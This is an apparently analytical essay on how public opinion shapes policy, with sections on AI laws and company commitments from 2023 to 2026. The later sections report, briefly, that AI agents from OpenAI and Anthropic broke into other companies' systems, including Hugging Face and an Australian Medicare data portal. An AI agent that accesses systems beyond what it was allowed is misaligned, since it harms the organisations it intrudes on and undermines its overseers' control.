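Twenty years later the sociologist Paul Burstein reviewed 30 studies of this kind. Opinion had a detectable effect in about three quarters of the relationships tested, and a clearly substantial one in at least a third. The effect was stronger on salient issues, and it usually remained after researchers accounted for parties, interest groups and elites. Three quarters is probably too high for policy in general, because scholars can only study issues that pollsters have asked about, and pollsters mostly ask about issues in the news.

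A newer review, *The Impact of Public Opinion and Advocacy on Public Policy* (2024), is much less encouraging. It covers articles published in 68 journals between 2000 and 2020 that estimated the effects of both public opinion and organised advocacy. Most often, neither had influenced policy. Unlike Burstein's review, it leaves out studies that measured opinion alone. Both reviews give reason not to assume that a popular AI law will pass, especially while voters rank AI near the bottom of their concerns.

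Opinion also reacts to policy. In 1995 Christopher Wlezien, whose model of voting and salience appeared earlier, compared the public to a thermostat. When people say that they want "more" of something, they are comparing what they would like with what they think they have:

demand for more = preferred level − current level

Suppose people want AI regulation at 60 on a scale of 0 to 100, and the current level is 20. They tell pollsters they want more. A law then raises the level to 50, so the gap between what they want and what they have shrinks from 40 to 10. Demand for more regulation falls by three quarters, although nobody has changed their mind about the right amount. If legislators then raised the level to 70, people would start asking for less.

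American defence spending followed this pattern. In early 1981 about half of the public told Gallup that the country was spending too little on defence. President Reagan then greatly increased the budget, and by 1985 only about one in ten thought so. A fall in support for "more regulation" could therefore mean that a campaign had succeeded, or that a weak law with a good name had satisfied people too early. In either case, support would fall only if voters noticed the law, which is less likely when an issue has low salience.

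### Average citizens, the affluent and interest groups

Page returned to the subject three decades later with Martin Gilens and reached a bleaker conclusion. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) used 1,779 poll questions from 1981 to 2002, each about a specific change in federal policy. For each question, they estimated support for the change among people at the middle of the income distribution and at the 90th percentile (a household income of about $146,000 a year in 2012 dollars). They also recorded the positions of powerful interest groups, then checked whether the government had made the change within four years.

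The opinions of average and affluent citizens were closely correlated (0.78, where 1 is the maximum). The views of average citizens, affluent citizens and interest groups each predicted policy when considered separately. Gilens and Page then used one statistical model to estimate the effect of each while holding the other two constant, and the estimated effect of average citizens' views fell almost to zero.

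| Whose support varies | Chance of adoption with low support | Chance of adoption with high support |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | about 30% | about 30% |
| Affluent citizens | 18% | 45% |
| Interest groups | 16% | 47% |

Low support among affluent citizens means that one in five were in favour, and high support means that four in five were. Interest groups did not make up for ordinary voters' weak influence, because the groups' combined positions had almost no relation to what average citizens wanted. Gilens and Page accept that policy agrees with the majority about two thirds of the time, but they call this "democracy by coincidence" because they think average citizens mostly win when richer people happen to agree with them.

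Several political scientists have disputed this. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Wlezien pointed out in 2017 that majorities of the middle and affluent groups had agreed on about 90% of the proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got the outcome they preferred 53% of the time. 185 fair coin tosses would split at least that unevenly almost half the time, so those proposals alone are weak evidence that the affluent control policy.

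Omar Bashir objected to the statistical model in 2015. It is hard to estimate the separate effects of two groups that want nearly the same things, and his simulations showed that the model could badly underestimate the influence of average citizens. The full model also explains only about 7% of the variation in outcomes. Peter Enns argued in 2015 that policy would look much the same whichever income group politicians followed, because support in both groups tends to be high or low on the same issues.

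These replies don't completely restore the older picture. Counting majorities is a crude way to measure disagreement, because a proposal with 51% support in one group and 49% in the other counts as a disagreement, while one with 95% and 55% does not. Citizens who win only because others agree with them also have no protection when the others change their minds. *Writing Your Representatives*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a 2021 review by Elkjær and Klitgaard of research on unequal influence, which found that results varied greatly with the method. The essay calls the evidence mixed, which seems right, and the data don't support the claim that average citizens have no influence.

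Another finding in the same data, that even popular changes often fail, has held up better and may matter more for AI. When 80% or more of the public wanted a change, it happened within four years only about 43% of the time. Even when both the affluent and the interest groups strongly favoured a change, it happened only 56% of the time. A bill in Congress has to get through committees, both chambers and the president, and its opponents need to stop it only once. If AI is an average issue, safety rules backed by large majorities therefore have a less than even chance of being adopted within four years, and this estimate does not account for AI's low salience.

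### Experiments on legislators

Researchers can randomly choose which legislators learn about public opinion, although they can't randomly assign the opinion itself. For *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (2011), Butler and Nickerson surveyed 10,690 people in New Mexico in 2008 about the governor's spending proposals. They sent a random half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote as their constituents wanted. *Information Spillovers* (Coppock, 2016) corrected an earlier claim that the effect was nearly twice as large when it included legislators who had heard the results from colleagues. The correction doesn't affect the original result, but there is no good evidence that legislators passed the information on to one another.

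In *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites*, Broockman and Skovron (2018) surveyed 3,765 politicians and found that state legislators of both parties greatly overestimated their constituents' support for conservative policies. Correcting such mistakes is harder than the New Mexico result suggests. In *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, Kalla and Porter (2020) offered 2,346 legislators a website with their constituents' views, but only 11% looked at it, and those who did became no more accurate. The New Mexico legislators may have paid attention because they were about to vote on the proposals in the survey.

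Messages from constituents can also change votes. Bergan (2023) reports in *Seeking Policy Impact?* that, in an experiment he ran in New Hampshire, emails in favour of smoke-free workplaces raised legislators' support in critical votes by about 20 percentage points. In 2011 he and Rick Cole tested phone calls in Michigan, where a coalition wanted a law against bullying in schools. A consulting firm rang voters, described the bill and connected willing voters to their own legislator. Bergan and Cole had randomly assigned each legislator to receive no calls or a target of 22, 33 or 65. Receiving any calls raised legislators' support by 11 to 12 percentage points, and a target of 65 calls worked no better than 22.

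Bergan (2015) warns that the effect would presumably be smaller on a prominent or partisan issue. Few people had heard of the Michigan bill, and the parties had no clear positions on it. The legislators were also unusually easy to reach. In New Hampshire, each represented only about 3,000 people and received about three emails. A member of the US House represents about 760,000 people, so the same share of constituents would send about 760 emails. Those would arrive among the 1,000 to 1,500 messages that a member of Congress typically received each week in 2013. *Writing Your Representatives* estimates that campaigners would need about 17,000 messages to change the outcome of one vote in Michigan and 2.2 million in Congress. The estimate for Congress is scaled up from two experiments on two state bills and has an uncertainty range of 810,000 to 17 million.

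What a constituent writes also makes a difference. In a later study, Bergan and two colleagues asked local politicians to judge an invented email about the minimum wage. Politicians who disagreed with the writer rated her as less informed, less sincere and less typical of the community. If she cited a study, politicians gave her more credit for understanding the issue. Citing a study is an easy step for anyone writing to a sceptical politician about AI, though the experiment measured respect for the writer and not votes.

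*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four experiments in which lobbyists won no measurable extra support from legislators. In a southern state, a disabled veteran who advocated for other veterans briefed some legislators on pending bills, and a legislative staff member gave others the same information. The outcome was whether a legislator publicly sponsored the bill.

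| Who briefed the legislator | Legislators sponsoring a bill, on average |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 16.3% |
| The veteran | 13.5% |
| The staff member | 26.7% |

The staff member happened to brief legislators about more popular bills. Adjusted for this, his effect was about four points, close to the five points he had achieved in an experiment the year before. The veteran had no detectable effect. In the other three experiments, lobbyists for colleges emailed legislators in a northern state asking them to tweet their support. The emails made no detectable difference, but hardly any legislators tweeted in any group, so a small effect would have been easy to miss.

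The same facts persuaded more legislators when they came from someone who worked for the legislature. This is relevant to the fellowships that place AI specialists in legislators' offices, though nobody has directly tested the value of those fellowships. However, the veteran visited each office only once, whereas groups such as ControlAI hope to build relationships over years. Camp and colleagues also cite an experiment in which lobbying a legislator's staff member worked over dinner but not in the capitol building.

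The experiments that changed how legislators voted, or which bills they sponsored, all concerned proposals already before them. They don't show whether an email can make a legislature take up a subject it has been ignoring, which is what AI campaigners often want.

### When a law becomes possible

The political scientist John Kingdon conducted 247 interviews over four years with people in and around the US government to learn how subjects in health and transport policy get onto the agenda. In his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* he described three processes that mostly run separately. Officials come to see some condition as a problem. Specialists develop proposals, often for years and sometimes before anyone wants them. Elections, changes in the national mood and pressure from organised groups alter what politicians can do. A law becomes likely when the three processes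 come together, in what he called a policy window.

Policy windows usually close quickly. The public loses interest, another crisis comes along, or a sympathetic chairman loses his seat. People with a favourite proposal therefore wait for a suitable problem and attach the proposal to it. Kingdon's theory fits many past cases, but it is hard to test, because when a proposal fails, one can always say that the window was never really open.

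Disasters can open a window for policy change. Thomas Birkland's 1997 book *After Disaster* calls them focusing events if they are sudden, rare and harmful, and officials and the public learn of them at the same time. Officials then cannot keep the problem quiet, and groups that had been losing the argument get a new hearing. In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground and spilled oil along the coast of Alaska. Congress had argued over liability for oil spills since the 1970s without passing a general law. In August 1990 it passed one, with no votes against it in either chamber. The law also required new tankers to have double hulls.

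Birkland also found that earthquakes led to more discussion of prevention in Congress than hurricanes did. He attributed this to an organised community of seismologists and engineers who had proposals ready. Hurricanes had no comparable group, so Congress mostly talked about relief for the victims.

The proposal that is ready when a disaster happens may have been designed for a different problem. Senator Estes Kefauver began investigating the high price of medicines in 1959, but by mid-1962 his drug bill had largely stalled. Americans then learned that thalidomide, a sedative sold in Europe, had caused terrible birth defects. Within months, Congress passed a version of the bill without Kefauver's price controls. The new law made manufacturers prove that their drugs worked, although the problem with thalidomide was that it was dangerous. An official had already used the existing law to keep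 it off the American market.

If an AI disaster happens, legislators will likewise turn to whatever drafts already exist, whether a company or a safety group wrote them. Policy specialists therefore have a reason to work out thresholds and inspections while few people care. Campaigners also have a reason not to judge this work by how many bills pass in a quiet year.

### The nuclear freeze and "The Day After"

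The American movement for a nuclear freeze is the closest precedent for a mass campaign against a technology that might end civilisation. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an arms control researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, making and deploying nuclear weapons. In June 1982 up to a million people marched to Central Park in New York. That autumn voters approved the freeze in nine of the ten states that held a referendum on it, and polls showed about 70% support nationally.

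The immediate effect in Washington was small. The House of Representatives rejected a freeze resolution by two votes in August 1982, then passed a weaker, non-binding one in May 1983. Later that month it also voted to release money for the MX, a new nuclear missile. The Senate set the freeze aside. In 1984 Walter Mondale, who supported the freeze, lost 49 states to Ronald Reagan, who opposed it. Many Americans must have favoured the freeze and voted for Reagan anyway, as the hypothetical voter Dana did with AI.

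The television film "The Day After" aired near the end of this campaign, on November 20, 1983. About 100 million Americans watched nuclear missiles destroy Kansas City and radiation sickness spread through a nearby town. Trippenbach and colleagues say the film succeeded in affecting both opinion and policy, but the evidence that it changed opinion is mixed. Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman compared people's answers from before and after the broadcast and found only modest effects, and quick national polls showed little change in views on arms control. Most people already feared nuclear war. The secretary of state also appeared on the same channel straight after the film to defend the government's policy.

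The claim that the film changed policy rests largely on its effect on Ronald Reagan. He saw it in October 1983 and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". In January 1984 he gave a much more conciliatory speech about the Soviet Union, and in December 1987 he and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty, which abolished a class of nuclear missiles. But Reagan had already said in April 1982 that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and his diary entry on the film also says that the country needed to keep a deterrent. He also had a more direct reason to worry in November 1983, when some Soviet officials feared that a NATO exercise might be cover for a real attack.

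Historians still disagree about what led to the treaty. Lawrence Wittner gives much of the credit to the peace movement. Others credit Reagan's military build-up, his dislike of nuclear weapons, or Gorbachev, who took power in 1985 with a failing economy and wanted to spend less on arms. The order of events helps distinguish these explanations. Reagan first offered to abolish the missiles in November 1981, weeks after huge protests in Western Europe against new American ones. Some of his officials liked the offer because they expected the Soviet Union to reject it, which it did. The new missiles arrived in late 1983 despite the protests, and the Soviet negotiators walked out three days after the film. Gorbachev accepted a very similar offer in 1987.

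Protest probably helped bring about the offer, and the political scientist Jeffrey Knopf makes a similar argument about other arms talks of the period. But protest can't easily explain why Moscow changed its answer after the American movement had shrunk. Supporters of the build-up can argue that Reagan needed missiles in Europe to have something to trade. Although the freeze itself was never adopted, the history shows that an offer made partly to calm the public can become a treaty when the politics change, just as Kefauver's stalled bill became a law.

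### Climate change as a contrast

For decades, wide public concern about climate change produced no major national law in the United States. In 1989, a year after the scientist James Hansen told the Senate that warming had begun, 63% of Americans told Gallup that they worried about it a great deal or a fair amount. In 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that would bind the United States but not developing countries such as China. The House narrowly passed a bill to limit emissions in 2009, but the Senate did not pass it. Congress passed a large climate law in 2022 with no Republican votes. It relied mainly on subsidies for clean energy, and in 2025 a Republican Congress cut many of them.

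People worried about climate change, but most worried more about other issues, while energy companies cared intensely about the cost of regulation. The damage was gradual, so no single disaster forced a decision. Once the parties had divided over climate policy, each new law also depended on which party was in power.

As with nuclear weapons, people can picture AI causing a sudden catastrophe, and a few countries could do much to prevent it by agreement. But governments owned the missiles, so Reagan could give them up without taking a useful product away from anyone. AI belongs largely to private companies with more than a billion users, which makes it closer to fossil fuels. The fear that China would ignore any limits is also almost the same as in the 1997 climate debate.

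The comparison with climate is too pessimistic because only a handful of companies build frontier models, and making them publish safety plans costs the public far less than replacing its power stations and cars. Political parties are also less divided over AI so far. However, a treaty to halt frontier AI would be harder to achieve than the INF Treaty, because American and Soviet inspectors could watch the other side's missiles being destroyed, whereas no government can yet reliably check what another is training in its data centres.

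## What moved AI laws and commitments from 2023 to 2026

American opinion on AI hardly changed after 2023. In every Pew survey from that year to 2026, about half of adults were more concerned than excited about it. Over the same years, governments passed some AI laws, vetoed or postponed others, and accepted promises from companies when they could have legislated. Steady opinion alone cannot explain why politicians rejected rules one year and approved them the next, though it may have been necessary for the approvals. It therefore helps to ask, for each decision, what else had changed shortly before and whether the public got what it had asked for.

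### Britain's summit and its missing law

In late May 2023, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Within a week, on May 30, hundreds of experts and executives signed the one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. On June 7, Sunak announced that Britain would host the first international summit on AI safety. At the summit, held at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that frontier models could do serious and even catastrophic harm. Around the same time, Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes.

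There is little sign that voters had demanded any of this. About 62% of people in a British survey from 2022–23 said that laws would make them more comfortable with AI, but Britons worried most about the economy, inflation and the health service. The government had also promised £100 million for a taskforce on advanced models in April, before the extinction statement appeared. Sunak's own interest in technology and the warnings of experts explain the summit well enough. The best evidence that public opinion played a part is Sunak's response to the extinction statement, in which he said that people would be concerned and that he wanted to reassure them. He may have been trying to address public worry before it led to demands for action.

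At the Bletchley summit, leading companies agreed to let governments test new models before release, but the agreement created no legal duty. Politico reported in April 2024 that most of them had not yet given the British institute that access. Later that year, the British and American institutes tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. The agreement eventually made at least one product safer in 2025, when the American institute found security flaws in an OpenAI agent and the company fixed them within one business day.

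Britain has done much less to make such tests compulsory. Labour won the election of July 2024 after promising binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models. *Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025) complained in December 2025 that the government had still not proposed a bill and that the technology secretary had ruled out a "big all-encompassing" one. In a poll of 1,928 British adults a few weeks earlier, 89% agreed that AI products should be held back until they are proved safe, even if this slows things down. Only 38% thought it important to keep up with other countries if that meant lighter rules.

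Parker works for the Ada Lovelace Institute, which commissioned the poll and wants stricter regulation. People also tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them, but most did not agree with the second statement, which was also worded to invite agreement. Ministers wanted investment and growth, and the Guardian reported in February 2025 that they had delayed the bill to align with the Trump administration. The public seems to have noticed that its wishes counted for less, since 84% were concerned that the government would put the technology sector's needs ahead of theirs.

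### One governor and two bills

California comes closest to a controlled comparison, because Governor Gavin Newsom decided on two frontier AI bills by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. He vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, and signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025.

| | SB 1047, September 2024 | SB 53, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Party in control | Democrats | Democrats |
| Americans more concerned than excited (Pew) | 51% | 50% |
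| Main duties | Reasonable care to prevent catastrophe, yearly outside audits, ability to shut a model down | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report incidents |
| Anthropic | Thought the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Endorsed the bill |
| State's expert panel | Did not exist yet | Had recommended transparency rules |
| Decision | Veto | Signature |

Party control and public concern were the same both times, so neither explains the change. The bill itself was much milder the second time.

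Polls on SB 1047 were also easy for a governor to dismiss. In three surveys that summer for the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, between 59% and 70% of Californians supported the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed it, found 28% in favour and 46% against, using a question that warned of state bureaucrats and of start-ups paying tens of millions of dollars in fines. Since support depended so heavily on how the bill was described, most people probably hadn't formed a view of it, and a politician had little reason to fear that they would remember how he dealt with it.

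OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed SB 1047, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other Democrats in Congress. Geoffrey Hinton, Elon Musk, the actors' union and more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies supported it. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill regulated models by size and cost, when a smaller model used for something sensitive might be more dangerous. This was a fair criticism, but SB 53 also relies on computing power, so it can't have been his only reason.

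After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics to study the question. Their report, published in June 2025, recommended transparency, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. Wiener then rewrote SB 53 to follow it. This is unusually direct evidence that specialists shaped a law. Carnegie California (2025) found that Californians were anxious and uncertain about the effects of AI, which may have made passing some law more attractive than passing none. But drafters could not tell from that anxiety whether to require an audit or a published framework.

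SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026. Most large developers already had safety frameworks, but the law immediately made it legally risky to ignore them. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required for that level of cyber risk. OpenAI denied this and argued that the group had misread an ambiguous passage. The Attorney General could now take such a dispute to court.

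### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with large majorities from both parties. It would have banned developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Supporters cited a poll in which more than 80% of New Yorkers favoured the bill.

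Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, but only after legislators agreed to replace much of the text. The new version largely follows SB 53. It drops the ban on unreasonably dangerous releases and cuts the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. It is stricter than California's law in requiring companies to report safety incidents within 72 hours. It also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

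Hochul weakened the bill despite its popularity, so public support did not determine its content. AI companies and investors had lobbied against the stronger version, and copying California's law spared them a second set of rules. President Trump had also just ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws, which gave New York a reason to choose a text that another large state was already defending. Public support may have made an outright veto unattractive, which would fit with the law keeping its name but losing its strongest clause. But Hochul did not say so, and a governor who wanted to please both sides would have done the same.

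### The vote against a ban on state laws

State legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150 (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026, *Mapping AI Policy*). The AI industry wanted Congress to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into a large budget bill, which the House passed on May 22. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

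The vote agreed with public opinion. The Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* reports that in a June YouGov poll of 763 voters, 55% opposed the ban, 18% supported it and 27% were unsure. Opponents outnumbered supporters among both Trump and Harris voters. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* reports higher opposition, at 70% overall and 68% among Republicans. The statement in that poll mentioned a threat to the protection of children, which probably explains part of the difference. Both sponsors had criticised the ban, though the YouGov question was neutral.

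Yet the Institute for Family Studies also writes that Americans did not know about the ban when the House passed it. The organised groups that did know had strong reasons to oppose it. According to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium For Now*, the opponents included legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors. State politicians dislike losing power to Washington on any subject. Parents whose children had died as a result of online harms also appealed to senators. Accounting Today's *Senate strips AI provision from tax bill* lists the investor Marc Andreessen and the founders of two defence technology companies among those who lobbied for the ban.

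Senate procedure helped the opponents too. A budget bill may contain only budget matters, so Ted Cruz, who led the effort, turned the ban into a condition for receiving federal grants. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) reports that campaigners then warned that states with AI laws could lose their share of $42 billion for broadband, not just of the $500 million set aside for AI. This gave senators from rural states a reason to oppose the ban even if they didn't care about AI.

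The ban came close to surviving, despite the lopsided vote. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, had agreed with Cruz on a five-year version that exempted some laws on children and on copying musicians' voices. Campaigners found what they considered a loophole in those exemptions, and Blackburn withdrew from the deal. Cruz claimed that the compromise could have "passed easily" if she had not, according to WCCB Charlotte's *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states*. Once the deal collapsed, senators had nothing to gain by defending a ban that was going to lose, and even Cruz voted to remove it.

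Blackburn's state, Tennessee, is home to the country music industry and has a law, the Elvis Act, that the ban might have blocked. She also announced a campaign for governor a few weeks later. So she had good reason to listen to Tennesseans, but mainly to an organised industry and to parents. This is probably the best case for public influence among the American laws, but even here the influence came through groups that cared intensely. The ban's opponents also had the easier task, since they only needed to stop a proposal.

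In the autumn after the vote, Republican leaders considered adding the ban to a military spending bill. A second YouGov poll, in the Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Reject AI Preemption in NDAA 3 to 1*, found 57% against the ban and 19% in favour, and Congress left the ban out of the bill. In an executive order on December 11, 2025, Trump told the Justice Department to set up a team to sue states over their AI laws. He also told the Commerce Department to list the state AI laws it considered too burdensome and to withhold some broadband money from states with such laws.

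The order went against a majority that had hardly changed in six months. The president's allies in the industry wanted it, and he believed that state laws would slow America in its competition with China. The consumer group Public Citizen counted more than 3,500 federal lobbyists working on AI in a single year, a quarter of all federal lobbyists and 170% more than three years before, Energy Daily reported. Opponents did win a concession, as the order directed officials to spare child-safety laws when they drafted a federal replacement for state laws.

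An executive order cannot repeal a state's law, and ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI despite the order. By late November, the privacy group EPIC had contested every federal move towards preemption since the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The bans proposed in Congress have become shorter. The 2025 ban would have lasted ten years, Blackburn's compromise five, and the House draft of June 2026 three, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

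Although none of this directly made a developer safer, California would almost certainly have been less confident in signing SB 53 in September 2025 if the Senate had voted the other way in July.

### Which risks persuade officials

Children came up repeatedly in the fight over the ban, and a Geneva Graduate Institute study, *Who, why, and when to regulate AI?*, suggests why raising the subject worked on Republicans. Abendroth-Dias first conducted 65 interviews with AI experts and government officials in the European Union and the United States, then used them to design an experiment with another 1,310 people. Each person in the experiment read about disinformation, job loss or harm to children online, chosen at random. Participants across the two stages included policymakers and their advisers, technology regulators, lobbyists, academics and members of the public.

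Disinformation and child safety affected conservatives' attitudes to regulation more than those of liberals, who supported it more strongly overall. Liberals' support may already have been too near the top of the scale to rise much. Political affiliation, gender and familiarity with AI were strong predictors of support. People unfamiliar with AI were less happy with what their government had done and more sceptical about leaving developers alone. Americans were happier than Europeans with their government's record on technology, although Europe had regulated far more. The two groups may have expected different things from their governments.

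The result on conservatives is the most useful for campaigners, because it implies that a Republican office may be open to an AI bill if the conversation starts with children. But everyone in the experiment read about some risk, so it can compare the three risks with each other but not with reading about no risk. It also didn't test extinction or loss of control. The participants were a mix of officials, lobbyists and ordinary citizens, and the result may not hold for the officials alone, who have to consider their party and their donors when they vote.

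Blackburn's conduct and the letter from Republican governors both fit the experimental finding. But Blackburn had worked on children's online safety for years, so the finding isn't needed to explain why she cared about it.

### Europe's delay

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties were to start in stages. Rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit, were due to apply in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member governments agreed on new dates. Most high-risk systems now have until December 2027 to comply, and AI built into regulated products such as machinery has until August 2028.

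No poll had shown Europeans asking for the delay. In a Eurobarometer survey published in early 2025, 84% said that AI at work needs careful management to protect privacy and ensure transparency. Lundgren and Tallberg concluded from their seven-country experiment that the EU's original approach was closer to what citizens want than the American or Chinese one, so retreating from it presumably moved policy further from public opinion. But pollsters seldom asked about the delay, and someone who wants careful management might accept 16 more months of preparation if the alternative is a rule nobody knows how to follow.

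The standards that would tell companies how to comply were late, and several governments had not yet named the authorities that would enforce them. This supports the view that unfinished technical work can hold back regulation. A delay also suited some European businesses and the Trump administration. The heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, had asked for a two-year pause in July 2025, and the administration was threatening tariffs against countries whose digital rules hurt American firms. Late standards could justify a short delay on their own, but the business campaign and the American threats help explain why the Commission packaged the delay with wider cuts to digital regulation.

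The delay gave companies that sell products such as hiring software more time, but it did not cover the duties on general-purpose models, which include frontier models. Those duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the accompanying code of practice, while Meta refused.

### Company leaders call for a slowdown

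In September 2026, pressure for change came from inside the industry. Jacob Coxon's resignation post appeared early that month. On Saturday, September 12, Dario Amodei published an essay arguing that companies must pace the development of frontier models. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk agreed within an hour, Sam Altman by lunchtime and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that evening.

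Amodei made the most detailed proposals. He wanted outside evaluators to have offices, access badges and company laptops so that they could observe safety work from inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this immediately and OpenAI said it would follow, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Amodei also wanted democratic governments to help companies agree on common standards and on limits to the pace of progress. He described three levels of difficulty for agreements with China. The easiest would be a ban on narrow, obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. The next would be testing models before release, perhaps through a global body, and the hardest would be a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. He added that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because otherwise Chinese developers would overtake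 them.

Public alarm probably affected the timing. The post had reached a very large audience, the elections were 51 days away, and members of Congress were begging the Speaker to keep the House in session to act on AI. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and ban the most advanced AI. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown whose terms others would set.

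Alarm is less likely to have changed what the leaders believed. Amodei had signed the employees' statement in July, before Coxon resigned, and the OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face by then. OpenAI had published its own call for compulsory national safety rules a few days before Amodei's essay. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had a more cynical explanation. He dared the companies to slow down without waiting for the government and wrote that otherwise it would look like "regulatory capture" or an election-season trick.

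His test is good but hard to apply. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports that Altman said progress should be "slower than it otherwise could be". Nobody can observe how fast it would otherwise have been, so almost any pace would be compatible with his statement. Seventeen days after Altman's statement, OpenAI presented a large set of products designed to make AI more persistent and independent. The promise about evaluators is easier to check, because it is possible to find out whether they have been given badges.

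### The White House Accord

Trump was dismissive at first, blaming "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger (The Times of Israel, *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*). But on September 29 he signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, part of Musk's SpaceX. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and letting companies police themselves. The accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards.

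Reporters asked the president about public opinion that day, so he was plainly aware of it. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll of September 17 to 20 in which 73% worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% said it would be good to slow AI down. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports another poll in which 67% disapproved of how Trump was handling AI. With an election a few weeks away, a public ceremony with the industry's leaders was an easy way for him to respond.

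Recent incidents with AI agents explain the content of the Accord better than voters' concerns do. Companies promised to work to ensure that their systems do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", which is what OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents had just done to other companies. Voters cared at least as much about jobs, and many were angry about data centres, but the Accord did nothing for workers, and Trump used the occasion to repeat his support for building more data centres. The Accord also did not slow AI development, so Mark Zuckerberg, who had objected to a coordinated slowdown, could sign it as easily as Amodei, who called it only "a start".

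The public had also asked for something firmer. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June survey of 1,007 likely voters, found that majorities in both parties supported compulsory safety standards and that 86% of respondents wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. The institute favours regulation, but the polls described earlier had similar results. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", which means nobody can enforce it. AI executives and investors were among the largest donors to a political committee allied with him. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave it $25 million in 2025. Those donations may help explain the Accord's mild terms, although Trump had opposed strict AI rules anyway.

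A task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, adopted its charter on October 15. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reports that it has 120 days to recommend how the government should handle AI, which would put the deadline in mid-February. The task force also asked the president's science advisers for a report on risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of the models themselves. On December 3 the six companies agreed to dates, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

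| By | Each company will |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee review compliance |

These promises are specific enough for journalists to check, which is an improvement on September. They are still voluntary, and they set no deadline for an auditor to finish. The White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, says only that companies "will aim" to hold the board meeting. Each company can also choose its own auditor and write its own minimum standards, so it could keep its promises by hiring a lenient auditor on December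 31 and giving it little to read.

The Accord is neither a law nor a binding commitment, so it is not a governance outcome by the definition used here. The task force counts as a governance outcome because setting it up was an official decision, but its recommendations may have no effect. The first deadline has not yet passed, so it is too early to know whether the Accord has changed any developer's behavior.

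### Australia after the Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The government learned of it only in September. The Australian technology magazine Information Age reported in November that the prime minister had called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", and that the government was planning a crackdown on AI.

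In September 2024 the Australian government proposed ten compulsory guardrails for high-risk AI. In a 2025 survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, 77% of Australians thought AI regulation was necessary and only 30% thought existing safeguards were adequate. The government nevertheless dropped the guardrails in December 2025 and said it would rely mainly on existing law.

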